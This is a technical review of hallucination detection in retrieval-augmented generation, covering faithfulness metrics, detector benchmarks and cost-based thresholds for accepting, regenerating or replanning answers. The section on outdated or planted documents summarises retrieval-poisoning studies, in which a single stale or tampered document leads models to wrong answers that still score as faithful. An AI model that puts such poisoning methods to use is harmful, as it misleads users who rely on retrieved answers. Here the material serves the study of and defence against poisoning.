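# From faithfulness scores to decisions: hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented generation

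## Retrieval-augmented generation and what a faithfulness score measures

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question and a large language model writes an answer from them. Search assistants, customer-service systems and company knowledge tools use RAG because a language model's own knowledge ends with its training data and seldom covers private documents. Retrieval makes invented content less common but doesn't eliminate it. Tamber, Bao and colleagues found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that language models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the documents, even when given the relevant text.

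Researchers call such content hallucination. A detector looks for it by comparing the answer with the evidence, meaning the passages or tool outputs the system retrieved. Most detectors report a score between 0 and 1. A human reader can treat a low score as a warning to check the answer, but a system that runs on its own has to use the score to choose among several next steps.

### From a question to a checked answer

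*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example about a subscription service. A user asks for the rules of the free trial. The retriever searches the company's documents, typically by turning the question into a vector and picking the passages with the closest vectors. It returns four sentences: only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension; only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may ask for one seven-day extension.

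The language model receives the question and these four sentences, then answers that the policy applies to all users, verification is not required, the trial lasts 14 days, verified new users can get one seven-day extension, and the trial includes priority email support. A detector then compares the answer with the sentences. Some of the answer matches them, some conflicts with them, and priority email support appears in none of them.

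This pipeline runs once, in a fixed order. In an agentic system, the language model also decides what to do next, and the steps repeat. In the loop that Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) formalize in *SoK*, the model starts with a working memory that holds only the user's question. At each step, it chooses to retrieve, reason, call a tool or stop. It adds search results and its own intermediate conclusions to the memory, and when it stops, it writes the final answer from everything in its memory. An unsupported conclusion at one step can therefore shape the next search query, and Mishra and colleagues count this compounding of errors among the main risks of such systems.

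Suppose the answer about the trial goes to a second program, one that opens accounts. A customer might wonder about the missing identity check, but the program will skip it. A step between the two programs therefore has to decide whether to pass the answer on. It can *accept* the answer and pass it on unchanged, or *regenerate* it from the evidence already in memory. It can also *replan*, which means changing the search or investigation plan and gathering new evidence, to add to the retrieved material in memory or replace it, before answering again. Some systems can also abstain by giving no answer, or escalate by handing the decision to a person.

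### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is the degree to which the evidence supports an answer's claims, where a claim is one statement small enough to check on its own. It does not depend on whether the evidence is true, so an answer that repeats an error in the evidence is faithful but false. An answer can also be true but unfaithful if the evidence does not support it.

Vectara, which develops the detector HHEM, publishes a test example in which the answer is true but unfaithful to the evidence. The evidence gives Berlin as the capital of France, and the answer gives Paris. HHEM scores the pair at 0.011, on a scale where 1 means full support, and this is correct as a measure of faithfulness. An answer can also be faithful but false. Suppose the subscription company cut its free trial to seven days last week, but the old page is still in the index. The answer "The free trial lasts 14 days"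 would be false even though the old page supports it.

Yu and colleagues give two practical reasons for restricting the evidence to retrieved documents. Terms differ between plans and change over time, so a model's memory of them is unreliable, and anyone can audit a verdict that depends only on the retrieved documents. However, a faithfulness detector does not catch errors that come from a wrong or outdated document.

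Unfaithful claims come in two forms, commonly called intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. As *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the terms, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain. In the paper's example of an extrinsic hallucination, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be correct, but the source does not give it.

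### How detectors produce their output

HHEM is a classifier. For the first open version, Vectara trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether one text follows from another, then trained it further on examples labelled for factual consistency. The model takes the source and the answer together and outputs one score. The score depends on which text is the source and which is the answer, and also on word order. If the source reads "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", the answer "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" scores only 0.054 in the later HHEM-2.1-Open. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* counts a score of 0.5 or less as a hallucination. Yu and colleagues use 0.32 as an illustrative score for the trial answer, which would be low enough to flag it but would not show which part is at fault.

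RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, gives the work to a judge, that is, a detector made from a prompted language model. The judge splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the evidence. The faithfulness score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. For the trial answer the check comes out like this:

| Claim | What the evidence contains | Verdict |
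|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Only new users are eligible | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Users must verify their identity first | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | The same figure | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Three sentences that together imply it | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Nothing | Baseless |

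Two claims out of five have support, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4.

The fraction depends on choices that aren't visible in the final number, starting with how the answer is split into claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) splits answers with fixed rules. One resulting claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison term but didn't include the date, and the verifier gave the whole claim a support probability of 0.00. Splitting the sentence in two would have produced one supported claim and one unsupported claim.

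The score also depends on how the judge reads the evidence. RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' detector, first checks each claim against short overlapping passages of the evidence and then against the whole. In the worked example, each passage is two sentences long, and none contains everything needed to confirm the seven-day extension. If the procedure stopped there, the answer would score 1/5. In the second check, the judge sees all three relevant sentences together, and the score rises to 2/5.

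*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) scores individual tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole claims. Kovács and Recski trained a network called ModernBERT on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model-written answers in which human annotators had marked the unsupported words. Given the evidence, the question and the answer, the network computes the probability that each token of the answer is hallucinated. LettuceDetect then merges neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a highlighted span. The spans show which parts of the answer may be hallucinated, but the output includes no passage from the evidence to explain why. A successor, described in KR Labs' model card *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b* (2026), also labels each span as a contradiction, a fabricated reference or an unsupported addition.

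Whatever the method, a yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, write the rule for an answer of *n* fragments like this:

accept if (number of unsupported fragments) / *n* ≤ α

In the trial answer the unsupported share is 3/5, so the system flags the answer with α at 0.5 and accepts it with α at 0.6. With α at 0, the system flags any answer that has an unsupported fragment, which is also the rule RT4CHART uses. A single bad claim is a smaller share of a longer answer, so a nonzero α is more likely to let it through. An answer with nineteen supported claims and one contradicted claim scores 0.95 and passes at any α of 0.05 or more, even if the contradicted claim is that nobody needs to verify their identity.

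### False alarms, misses, ranking and calibration

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a sound claim or answer, and makes a miss when it passes an unsound one. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of unsound items that the detector flags, so misses lower it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

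Mulakkayala and colleagues report full counts for their claim verifier, a prompted language model that assigns each claim a probability of support. They could match 6,921 claims to the human annotations in RAGTruth, and 1,206 of these overlapped a passage annotators had marked as unsupported. With the threshold at 0.50, the verifier flagged 2,584 claims. It caught 1,035 of the unsupported claims and missed 171, a recall of 0.858. The other 1,549 flags were false alarms, so precision was 0.401. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 reduced false alarms to 1,098 but raised misses to 254. All the claims came from answers that another detector had already flagged, so the proportions would differ on unfiltered answers.

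The same verifier has an AUROC of 0.881, which sounds much better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a detector ranks claims. It is the probability that the detector rates a random unsupported claim as riskier than a random supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with a good AUROC can still have a bad threshold.

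A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the evidence should support about 80 percent of the claims to which it assigns a support probability of 0.8. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving every score leaves the order of the claims and the AUROC unchanged, but a cut-off at 0.5 then flags nearly every claim. The verifier's scores appear uncalibrated. Among the claims it rated below 0.10, annotators had marked only 46 percent as unsupported, whereas calibrated scores would imply more than 90 percent. Gaps in the annotation may explain part of the difference.

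### How good current detectors are

Detectors' scores depend heavily on the test. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on errors that models made unprompted and errors that a model produced on request. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on the requested errors but only 0.663 on TRIVIA+, the paper's new collection of unprompted ones. The best of the six detector set-ups compared on TRIVIA+, a plain judge using the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.694. All six did worse on longer evidence. The judge fell from 0.712 on evidence under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on evidence over 5,000, and several others dropped to about 0.5. TRIVIA+ is hard by design, since the researchers chose questions on which a strong model's answer had little wording in common with the reference answer. A single human annotator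 was right only about 77 percent of the time, so the researchers collected several votes per item.

Older benchmarks have labeling problems too. When other researchers re-annotated 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, a detector that found the missing spans would have been charged with false positives. Yu and colleagues tested several detectors on this corrected set, called RAGTruth++, and on their own wider re-annotation, RAGTruth-Enhance. The table cells give precision, recall and F1 for whole answers.

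| Detector | RAGTruth++ | RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.845 / 0.718 / 0.776 | 0.781 / 0.920 / 0.845 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.808 / 0.983 / 0.887 | 0.663 / 0.992 / 0.795 |
| HHEM | 1.000 / 0.269 / 0.424 | 0.894 / 0.608 / 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 / 0.233 / 0.371 | 0.907 / 0.545 / 0.681 |

HHEM and LettuceDetect were seldom wrong when they flagged an answer, but they missed roughly three in four unsound answers on RAGTruth++. Checking claim by claim caught far more. GLM-4.7, a newer judge model, missed almost none, but it raised many more false alarms on the larger set. The team behind RT4CHART also produced the RAGTruth-Enhance labels, using a language model to pick the cases for review, so RT4CHART's lead there deserves some caution. The comparable figures for RAGAS are old. In February 2025, Kovács and Recski reported that it had 62.0 percent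 precision and 44.8 percent recall on the original RAGTruth labels.

Short texts are easier to judge. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged summaries of news articles and agreed with the benchmark labels in 86 to 89 percent of cases. But on one of the two datasets, a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 82 percent, because only 18.4 percent of the summaries contained a hallucination. Where both models disagreed with the label, human reviewers sided with the models in 71 percent of cases on one dataset and 87 percent on the other. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

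Another family of detectors examines the model that wrote the answer instead of the evidence. These methods compare several sampled answers, or use token probabilities or internal activations. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 of them on 17 datasets. On RAGTruth, MIND, a method that uses internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.84 on answers written by Qwen3-14B and 0.63 on answers written by Llama-3.2-3B. A detector chosen for one model may therefore do poorly on another, and methods that need activations can't be used with models that users can reach only through an API.

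Two detectors with the same name can differ just as much. In Vectara's tests on RAGTruth summaries, the commercial HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8 percent of hallucinated summaries at every evidence length, while the free HHEM-2.1-Open caught at most 37.7 percent. The free version's median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.643, above the 0.5 cut-off.

The most worrying figures for agents concern code. KR Labs tested detectors on 2,015 answers from coding agents and reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsound answers caught and the share of sound answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. HHEM-2.1 scored 0.497, and the detectors Lynx-8B and Granite Guardian scored 0.526 and 0.538. MiniCheck, another detector, flagged every answer. *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b* explains that a newly written patch does not appear word for word in the evidence, so these detectors treat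 correct code as unsupported. KR Labs' own model, trained on such answers, reached an F1 of 0.835 on them.

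## Why answers with the same score can need different actions

A program that reads only a faithfulness score has to treat all answers with the same score alike. If two answers score 0.8, but one needs a new search and the other needs no action, no threshold can separate them.

In the free-trial example, suppose the system answers the question about the trial's rules four times. Each answer makes five claims, and the evidence supports four of them. A detector that counts supported claims, as RAGAS does, gives each answer 4/5. The table lists the unsupported claim from each of these answers. Its last row comes from another answer, which scores 5/5.

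| Claim | What the evidence contains | Score | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can ask for two extensions | Nothing, because the retriever missed the rule on extensions | 4/5 | Replan |
| Users can ask for two extensions | Users can ask for one | 4/5 | Regenerate |
| It's worth setting a reminder for the last day | Nothing | 4/5 | Accept |
| Eligible users get a seven-day extension | Eligible users may ask for one | 4/5 | Regenerate, if a program acts on the answer |
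| The trial lasts 14 days | The same figure, on an outdated page | 5/5 | Replan |

The claim about two extensions appears in two answers, which could be identical word for word. In one case, the retriever missed the rule and the model guessed. Rewriting the answer from the same evidence could at best remove the guess, and the user still wouldn't learn how many extensions there are. In the other case, the model had the rule but misread it, so a new search would only return the same sentence.

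Separate labels for contradicted and baseless claims, like those in the earlier table, would distinguish these two answers, but not the guess from the reminder, since both are baseless and only the guess can do harm. The claim that eligible users "get" an extension is close to the evidence, and a customer who wants more time will probably contact the company anyway. But a program that used this claim to set expiry dates would give every new account 21 days.

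### Missing evidence and misread evidence

RAG systems can answer a question even when the evidence is missing. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) built a knowledge base of 1,000 web documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions, and found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. They asked three commercial RAG products each of those 18 questions three times. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai and the sample is small, so the ranking matters less than the fact that every product sometimes answered without evidence. Many of the answers were correct (33 of Google's 53), presumably because the model had learned the fact in training. When the knowledge base doesn't contain the answer, regenerating or searching it again doesn't help, so the system should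 use another source or abstain.

Some metrics give higher scores when evidence is missing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports average faithfulness between 0.893 and 0.902 for answers written from retrieved passages, and 0.978 for answers written without any. The metric, from the evaluation toolkit DeepEval, penalizes only claims that contradict the evidence, so it has no claims to penalize when there is no evidence.

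Failures to use available evidence are harder to count. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 smaller ones. Three models answered each of these from the retrieved passages alone, from the passages plus their own knowledge, and from their own knowledge alone. Retrieval found nothing relevant for 7.0 percent of the medical questions and 5.8 percent of the questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge set that requires combining documents. For another 28.4 percent of the medical questions and 42.3 percent of the HotpotQA questions, the passages looked relevant, but the model failed when it used them alone and succeeded when it could use its own knowledge. Elchafei and colleagues call this evidence "overridden" and conclude that generation is the main problem.

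The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an answer from passages alone also fails when the passages are on topic but lack the fact. In the paper's worked example, about an Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, the best passage had a similarity of 0.82 to the question, but the model's answer had a support score of 0.00 against the passages. Some of the "overridden" cases may therefore need a new search. The models also differed a lot. On the medical questions, retrieval failures were more common than overridden evidence for Gemini 2.0 Flash (20.6 against 12.5 percent), while GPT-4o mini had almost no retrieval failures.

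*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), whose failure taxonomy draws on more than 150 papers, reports a more even split, with 40.9 percent of RAG failures at retrieval and 30.9 percent at generation. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a cause between the two, in which the retriever finds the right passage but the system leaves it out when packing passages into the prompt. The system then has to repack the prompt, because neither another search nor another draft from the same prompt would fix the problem.

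### Claims that matter more than others

A faithfulness score also gives a piece of advice the same weight as a key fact. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran RAGAS on 20 responses and compared the scores with hand labels. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, and no threshold separated those five from the rest. RAGAS had counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the evidence and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A system that regenerates an answer until its score improves may therefore remove statements that it lacks information.

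The same pilot contains the reverse case, in which a tiny change of wording alters the meaning. The evidence stated that most programmes require an English test score of 6.5, but a model dropped "most" and answered that the score needed is 6.5. An applicant who reads this answer can check with the university, but software that uses it to screen applications would wrongly reject people who meet a programme's lower requirement.

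The measured rate of such changes depends on the judge. For the same answers, the share of question parts covered by the evidence that had an added or strengthened claim was 2 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and 17 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mohammadi alone wrote all 30 test cases and labelled the responses, so the rates are rough, but the examples are easy to recognise.

Averaging makes a decisive error even harder to see. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o falsify the most important piece of information in model-written answers to 6,733 questions, then measured the share of claims that a trusted source supports. On questions with a single correct answer, the average share fell only from 82.6 to 76.6 percent, because the falsified fact was one claim among about 22. When GPT-4o removed the key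 fact instead, the share didn't fall at all, because an answer can omit what the question asks for, such as the number of planets, and still have every claim supported.

Wanner and colleagues propose having a language model mark the claims that are vital to the question, then flagging an answer if any vital claim lacks support. On the single-answer questions, this method flagged 89.5 percent of the falsified answers and 45.0 percent of the unaltered ones. Some of the flags on unaltered answers may be right, since nobody had checked that those answers were correct, but a system that replanned after every flag would replan very often.

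Agents pose a further difficulty because "vital" here means vital to the person who asked. In the trial example, the user may care most about the length of the trial, while the program that opens accounts depends on the identity check. A detector given only the question and the answer cannot identify which claims the next program will act on, so the designer has to specify them.

### Full marks from outdated or planted documents

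Old documents can stay in the index after guidance changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had reversed or replaced its earlier position. The study took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval and asked them again with one document stating the old position. With that document added, GPT-5.5 no longer answered correctly on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had got right. The study also compared prompts on two open models. With no instruction about the document, a Llama model lost 30 percent of its correct medical answers and a Qwen model lost 37 percent. With an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, which is close to what many RAG prompts contain, the losses rose to 66 and 75 percent.

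A faithfulness score does not show that such an answer needs a newer document, and even a new search may return the old version. Old and new versions of a fact name the same person or product, so similarity gives no reason to rank the newer one higher. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 892 real facts that changed over time, such as a player's team. Two ways of managing an agent's memory returned the same top result for every query. Yet when the statements had no dates, accuracy differed between the two methods by 29.5 points for one model that read the results and 65.6 for the other. Since the top result was the same, the difference must have come from the results below it.

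Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with today's date set either before or after the guidance changed. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A system that replans because of a stale source should therefore check the period in which a rule applies, as well as the date of the page.

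Plain errors in a knowledge base have a similar effect. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions together with reference documents. The models got at least 98.6 percent right with clean documents, but between 25 and 76 percent with documents that supported a plausible wrong answer. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with these altered documents than with none. This is an extreme test because every retrieved document was wrong. The models got 75 to 95 percent right when the search could return clean and altered versions together.

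Someone can also plant a false document. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy RAG* that an answer faithful to such a document scores well on current faithfulness metrics. Their tool, which also checks the documents, reliably caught crude tampering but missed most subtle alterations.

### What it costs not to know the cause

A detector can flag an answer without giving the cause, and a small calculation shows how much knowing the cause would help. Suppose half the flagged answers need regeneration and half need new evidence. Regeneration has a loss of 1, replanning a loss of 10, and accepting a wrong answer a loss of 50.

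The ratio between the first two costs is realistic. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a framework for checking reports that teams of AI agents write about technical incidents. In this framework, regeneration takes one extra call to a language model, whereas replanning sends agents to query live systems again and typically costs 10 to 100 times as much. The cost of 50 and the even split are assumptions.

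A system that can't tell the causes apart can replan every time, at a cost of 10. A system that knows the cause regenerates half the answers and replans for the other half:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

Not knowing the cause therefore costs 4.5 per flagged answer, nearly half the bill.

A designer could reply that the system doesn't need to know the cause in advance. It can regenerate first, run the detector again, and replan only if the new answer still fails. If the second check is perfect, every answer costs 1 for the regeneration, and half of them cost another 10:

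1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

This is a good objection. Compared with knowing the cause, the only waste is an unnecessary regeneration in half the cases, a small loss of 0.5 on average. With a perfect detector, there would be little reason to diagnose the cause.

Real detectors miss errors, though. Let *m* be the share of still-wrong answers that the second check passes. Each of these costs 50 instead of 10, so the average becomes:

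1 + 0.5 × [(1 − *m*) × 10 + *m* × 50] = 6 + 20*m*

If the check misses 30 percent, the cost is 12, more than the cost of replanning every time. The two costs are equal at a miss rate of 20 percent.

| Strategy | Average cost per flagged answer |
|---|---|
| Know the cause and act on it | 5.5 |
| Regenerate first, perfect second check | 6 |
| Always replan | 10 |
| Regenerate first, second check misses 30 percent | 12 |
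| Regenerate and accept without a second check | 26 |

Current detectors fall on both sides of the break-even point. At the miss rates that Yu and colleagues measured on RAGTruth++, the loss would be about 11.6 for RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini as its judge, 6.3 with GLM-4.7, and more than 20 for HHEM. These rates come from first drafts. A second draft may be harder to judge, because the model may have kept the error and only reworded it to sound closer to the evidence, and each further retry adds another chance that the detector will pass a wrong answer.

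False alarms also raise the average cost, but by less than misses do. If the second check wrongly flags a share *f* of the answers that regeneration has fixed, each flagged answer leads to a needless replan, and the average cost rises by 5*f*. A false-alarm rate of 10 percent therefore adds 0.5, while a miss rate of 10 percent adds 2. With these costs, a designer should prefer a strict second check.

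The example assumes that regeneration always fixes a misreading but never makes up for missing evidence, that replanning always fixes both, and that every flagged answer is wrong. The last assumption understates the value of knowing the cause, because the right action for a harmless addition is to accept it, which costs nothing. If a fifth of the flagged answers were harmless and the rest split evenly between the other two causes, always replanning would still cost 10, while choosing the action by cause would cost 4.4. The best action also depends on the relative costs. At the top of Kamelhar's range, replanning would cost 100, so if the damage from a wrong answer were only 50, it would be better never to replan.

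The figure of 5.5 also assumes that the diagnosis is free and always right. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested diagnosis in agents that search several times before answering. They introduced a fault at a known search step, let the agent continue, and then checked whether various methods could identify that step. When the fault was in the second or third search, a language-model judge and a method that repairs one step at a time found the right step in only 25 to 48 percent of failed runs. Both methods were given the correct answer, which a working system would not have. The prompt for classifying generation errors in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) also includes the correct answer alongside the wrong one.

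Naming the exact step is harder than choosing between regenerating and replanning, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they can help estimate how accurate a diagnosis must be to be better than none. Suppose it is right with probability *a* for both kinds of failure and no second check follows. Mistaking a misreading for missing evidence costs 10. Mistaking missing evidence for a misreading costs 51, because the system regenerates uselessly and then gives a wrong answer. The average cost is 30.5 − 25*a*, which is below 10 only if the diagnosis is right more than 82 percent of the time. If a perfect second check does follow, the diagnosis has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to beat simply regenerating first.

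### When one score is enough

The cause of a low score makes no difference if the system has only two actions. A customer-service assistant that can either send its answer or pass the question to a colleague will pass the question on whether the answer is a guess or a misreading. One score with one threshold is enough for that choice, although it will still miss outdated sources and give trivial and decisive claims the same weight.

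One score may also be enough if most failures have the same cause. Let *p* be the share of flagged answers that need new evidence. Regenerating first costs 1 + *p*(10 + 40*m*). This costs less than always replanning if *p* is below 18 percent, even when the second check catches nothing. Replanning straight away costs less if *p* is above 90 percent, even when the check is perfect. Between those values, the better choice depends on the detector.

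Published figures don't establish what share of a typical system's failures need new evidence. In Elchafei and colleagues' HotpotQA results, retrieval found nothing relevant in about 12 percent of failures, which favours regenerating first, though the true share that needs new evidence is probably higher. *The Deterministic Horizon* implies a share of about 57 percent, counting only retrieval and generation failures. At that level, regenerating first is worthwhile only if the second check misses fewer than about one wrong answer in seven. Kamelhar reports, without giving figures, that loose write-ups of adequate evidence dominate in production logs. A team can estimate its own share by having people sort a sample of flagged answers by cause.

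A human reader needs less from a score than a program does, because the reader only uses it to decide which answers to check. Someone who sees a low score can open the passages, notice that the rule on extensions is missing, and ignore the advice about a reminder. Outdated sources are still a problem, because the reader has to know how old the page is. When *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services, only Anthropic's replies showed when the service had fetched each page. For the other services, the researchers could not reliably tell an outdated answer from a wrong one.

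## Setting thresholds from the costs of each action

The customer-service assistant that can only send its answer or ask a colleague needs one threshold. The best value depends on how bad an error is compared with taking up the colleague's time, though many detectors default to 0.5. A system that can accept, regenerate or replan needs two thresholds, which also depend on how often each repair works.

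### Accept or escalate

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is sound. Escalating costs the same whether or not the answer is sound. Accepting costs nothing if it is sound and the full cost of an error if it isn't, so the average cost of accepting is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

*p* < 1 − (cost of escalating) / (cost of an error)

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if *p* is calibrated. If an error costs four times as much as escalating to a person, the threshold is 0.75. If it costs 20 times as much, the threshold is 0.95. The usual default of 0.5 suits a system in which an error costs only twice as much as escalating.

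The rule assumes that the colleague is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption by replacing the 1 in the formula with *q*, the probability that the colleague is right. With *q* at 0.9 and a cost ratio of 4, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65, because the colleague would get some escalated questions wrong too. The paper also counts the cost of the steps an agent would still have to take on its own, which raises the threshold early in a long task.

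A biased estimate of *p* has the same effect as a wrong threshold. When a wrong answer costs 4 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 0.75. If the estimates are 0.1 too high, the system accepts answers whose true probability of being right is as low as 0.65. The expected cost of accepting such an answer is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times the cost of escalating it.

### The thresholds that language models use

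When a language model chooses whether to act on its own or escalate for help, it behaves as if it had a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in eight models. The models predicted outcomes from four sets of real records, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple decision tree on similar cases. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. The implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which a fitted line puts the model's escalation rate at 50%.

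The last column of the table gives the cost of an error for which each threshold would be right, calculated by using the cost rule in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
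| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the stated accuracy were perfect. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. A team that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would get a system that behaves as if errors were about five times as bad, even with the same prompt.

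The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the decision tree's figure, their escalation rates implied average self-estimates between 76 and 97 percent, while their actual averages were between 75 and 80 percent. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80 percent against an actual 78, but its individual estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some toxic-comment cases.

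DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and counted how often their choices matched the rule. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share rose only from 62.0 to 63.9 percent. Letting the model reason at length without mentioning costs left the share at 61.9 percent, while doing both raised it to 78.8 percent. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7 percent to 75.8 percent with the cost statement, 73.2 percent with more reasoning and 87.1 percent with both.

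Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of using the stated accuracy to calculate the expected cost of an error and comparing that with the cost of escalating. The trained model then chose correctly in at least 98 percent of cases on every dataset, including one not used in training. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time. The training had taught the model the arithmetic, which a designer with a good estimate of *p* can do in one line of code, but not how to tell when it was wrong.

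An agent can also receive the estimates in its prompt. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), the prompt gives the agent its chance of answering correctly with and without a search, and a discount factor for each step of delay. If the chances are 0.8 with a search and 0.6 without, and the discount factor is 0.9, searching is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Answering immediately is worth 0.6, so the agent should search.

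### Accept, regenerate or replan

With three actions, the designer also needs to know how often each repair works. Let *L* be the cost of an error, *r* the cost of regenerating and *R* the cost of replanning. Let *g* be the chance that regeneration repairs an unsound answer, and *h* the chance that replanning does. Suppose for now that neither damages a sound answer and that no second check follows. The expected costs are:

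| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Regenerate | *r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)*L* |
| Replan | *R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L* |

Comparing the rows in pairs gives the two cut-offs. Regenerating costs less than accepting when

*p* < 1 − *r* / (*gL*)

and, if *h* is greater than *g*, replanning costs less than regenerating when

*p* < 1 − (*R* − *r*) / ((*h* − *g*)*L*)

If *L* = 100, *r* = 2, *R* = 20, *g* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.9, the cut-offs are 1 − 2/40 = 0.95 and 1 − 18/50 = 0.64. The system should accept an answer that scores above 0.95, regenerate between 0.64 and 0.95, and replan below 0.64.

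If regeneration repairs only 5 percent of unsound answers, the system no longer needs the middle tier, regeneration. Regenerating has a lower expected cost than accepting only when *p* is below 0.60, but replanning has a lower expected cost than regenerating whenever *p* is below 0.79. The system should therefore replan below 0.78, where replanning and accepting have equal expected costs, and accept above it. The next table gives the expected costs at three values of *p*.

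| *p* | Accept | Regenerate, *g* = 0.4 | Regenerate, *g* = 0.05 | Replan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 20.3 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 14 | 21 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 32 | 49.5 | 25 |

There is a simple test for whether a middle tier can exist at all. The upper cut-off must be higher than the lower one, which reduces to

*g* / *r* > *h* / *R*

The regeneration tier exists only if regeneration repairs more answers per unit of cost than replanning does. This test doesn't depend on the cost of an error, so a team can apply it before agreeing on how bad an error is. In the example, *g* must be above 2 × 0.9/20 = 0.09. Just above that value the tier is very narrow, and at *g* = 0.10 it runs only from 0.775 to 0.80.

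Three tiers are therefore justified only if regeneration works often enough, and a team has to measure this on its own system. It can regenerate a sample of answers known to be unsound and count how many come out sound. If 9 out of 100 do, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 16 percent, so a small sample may not show whether regeneration works often enough. The sample should also come from the range of scores where the system would regenerate, because very low scores may more often reflect missing evidence.

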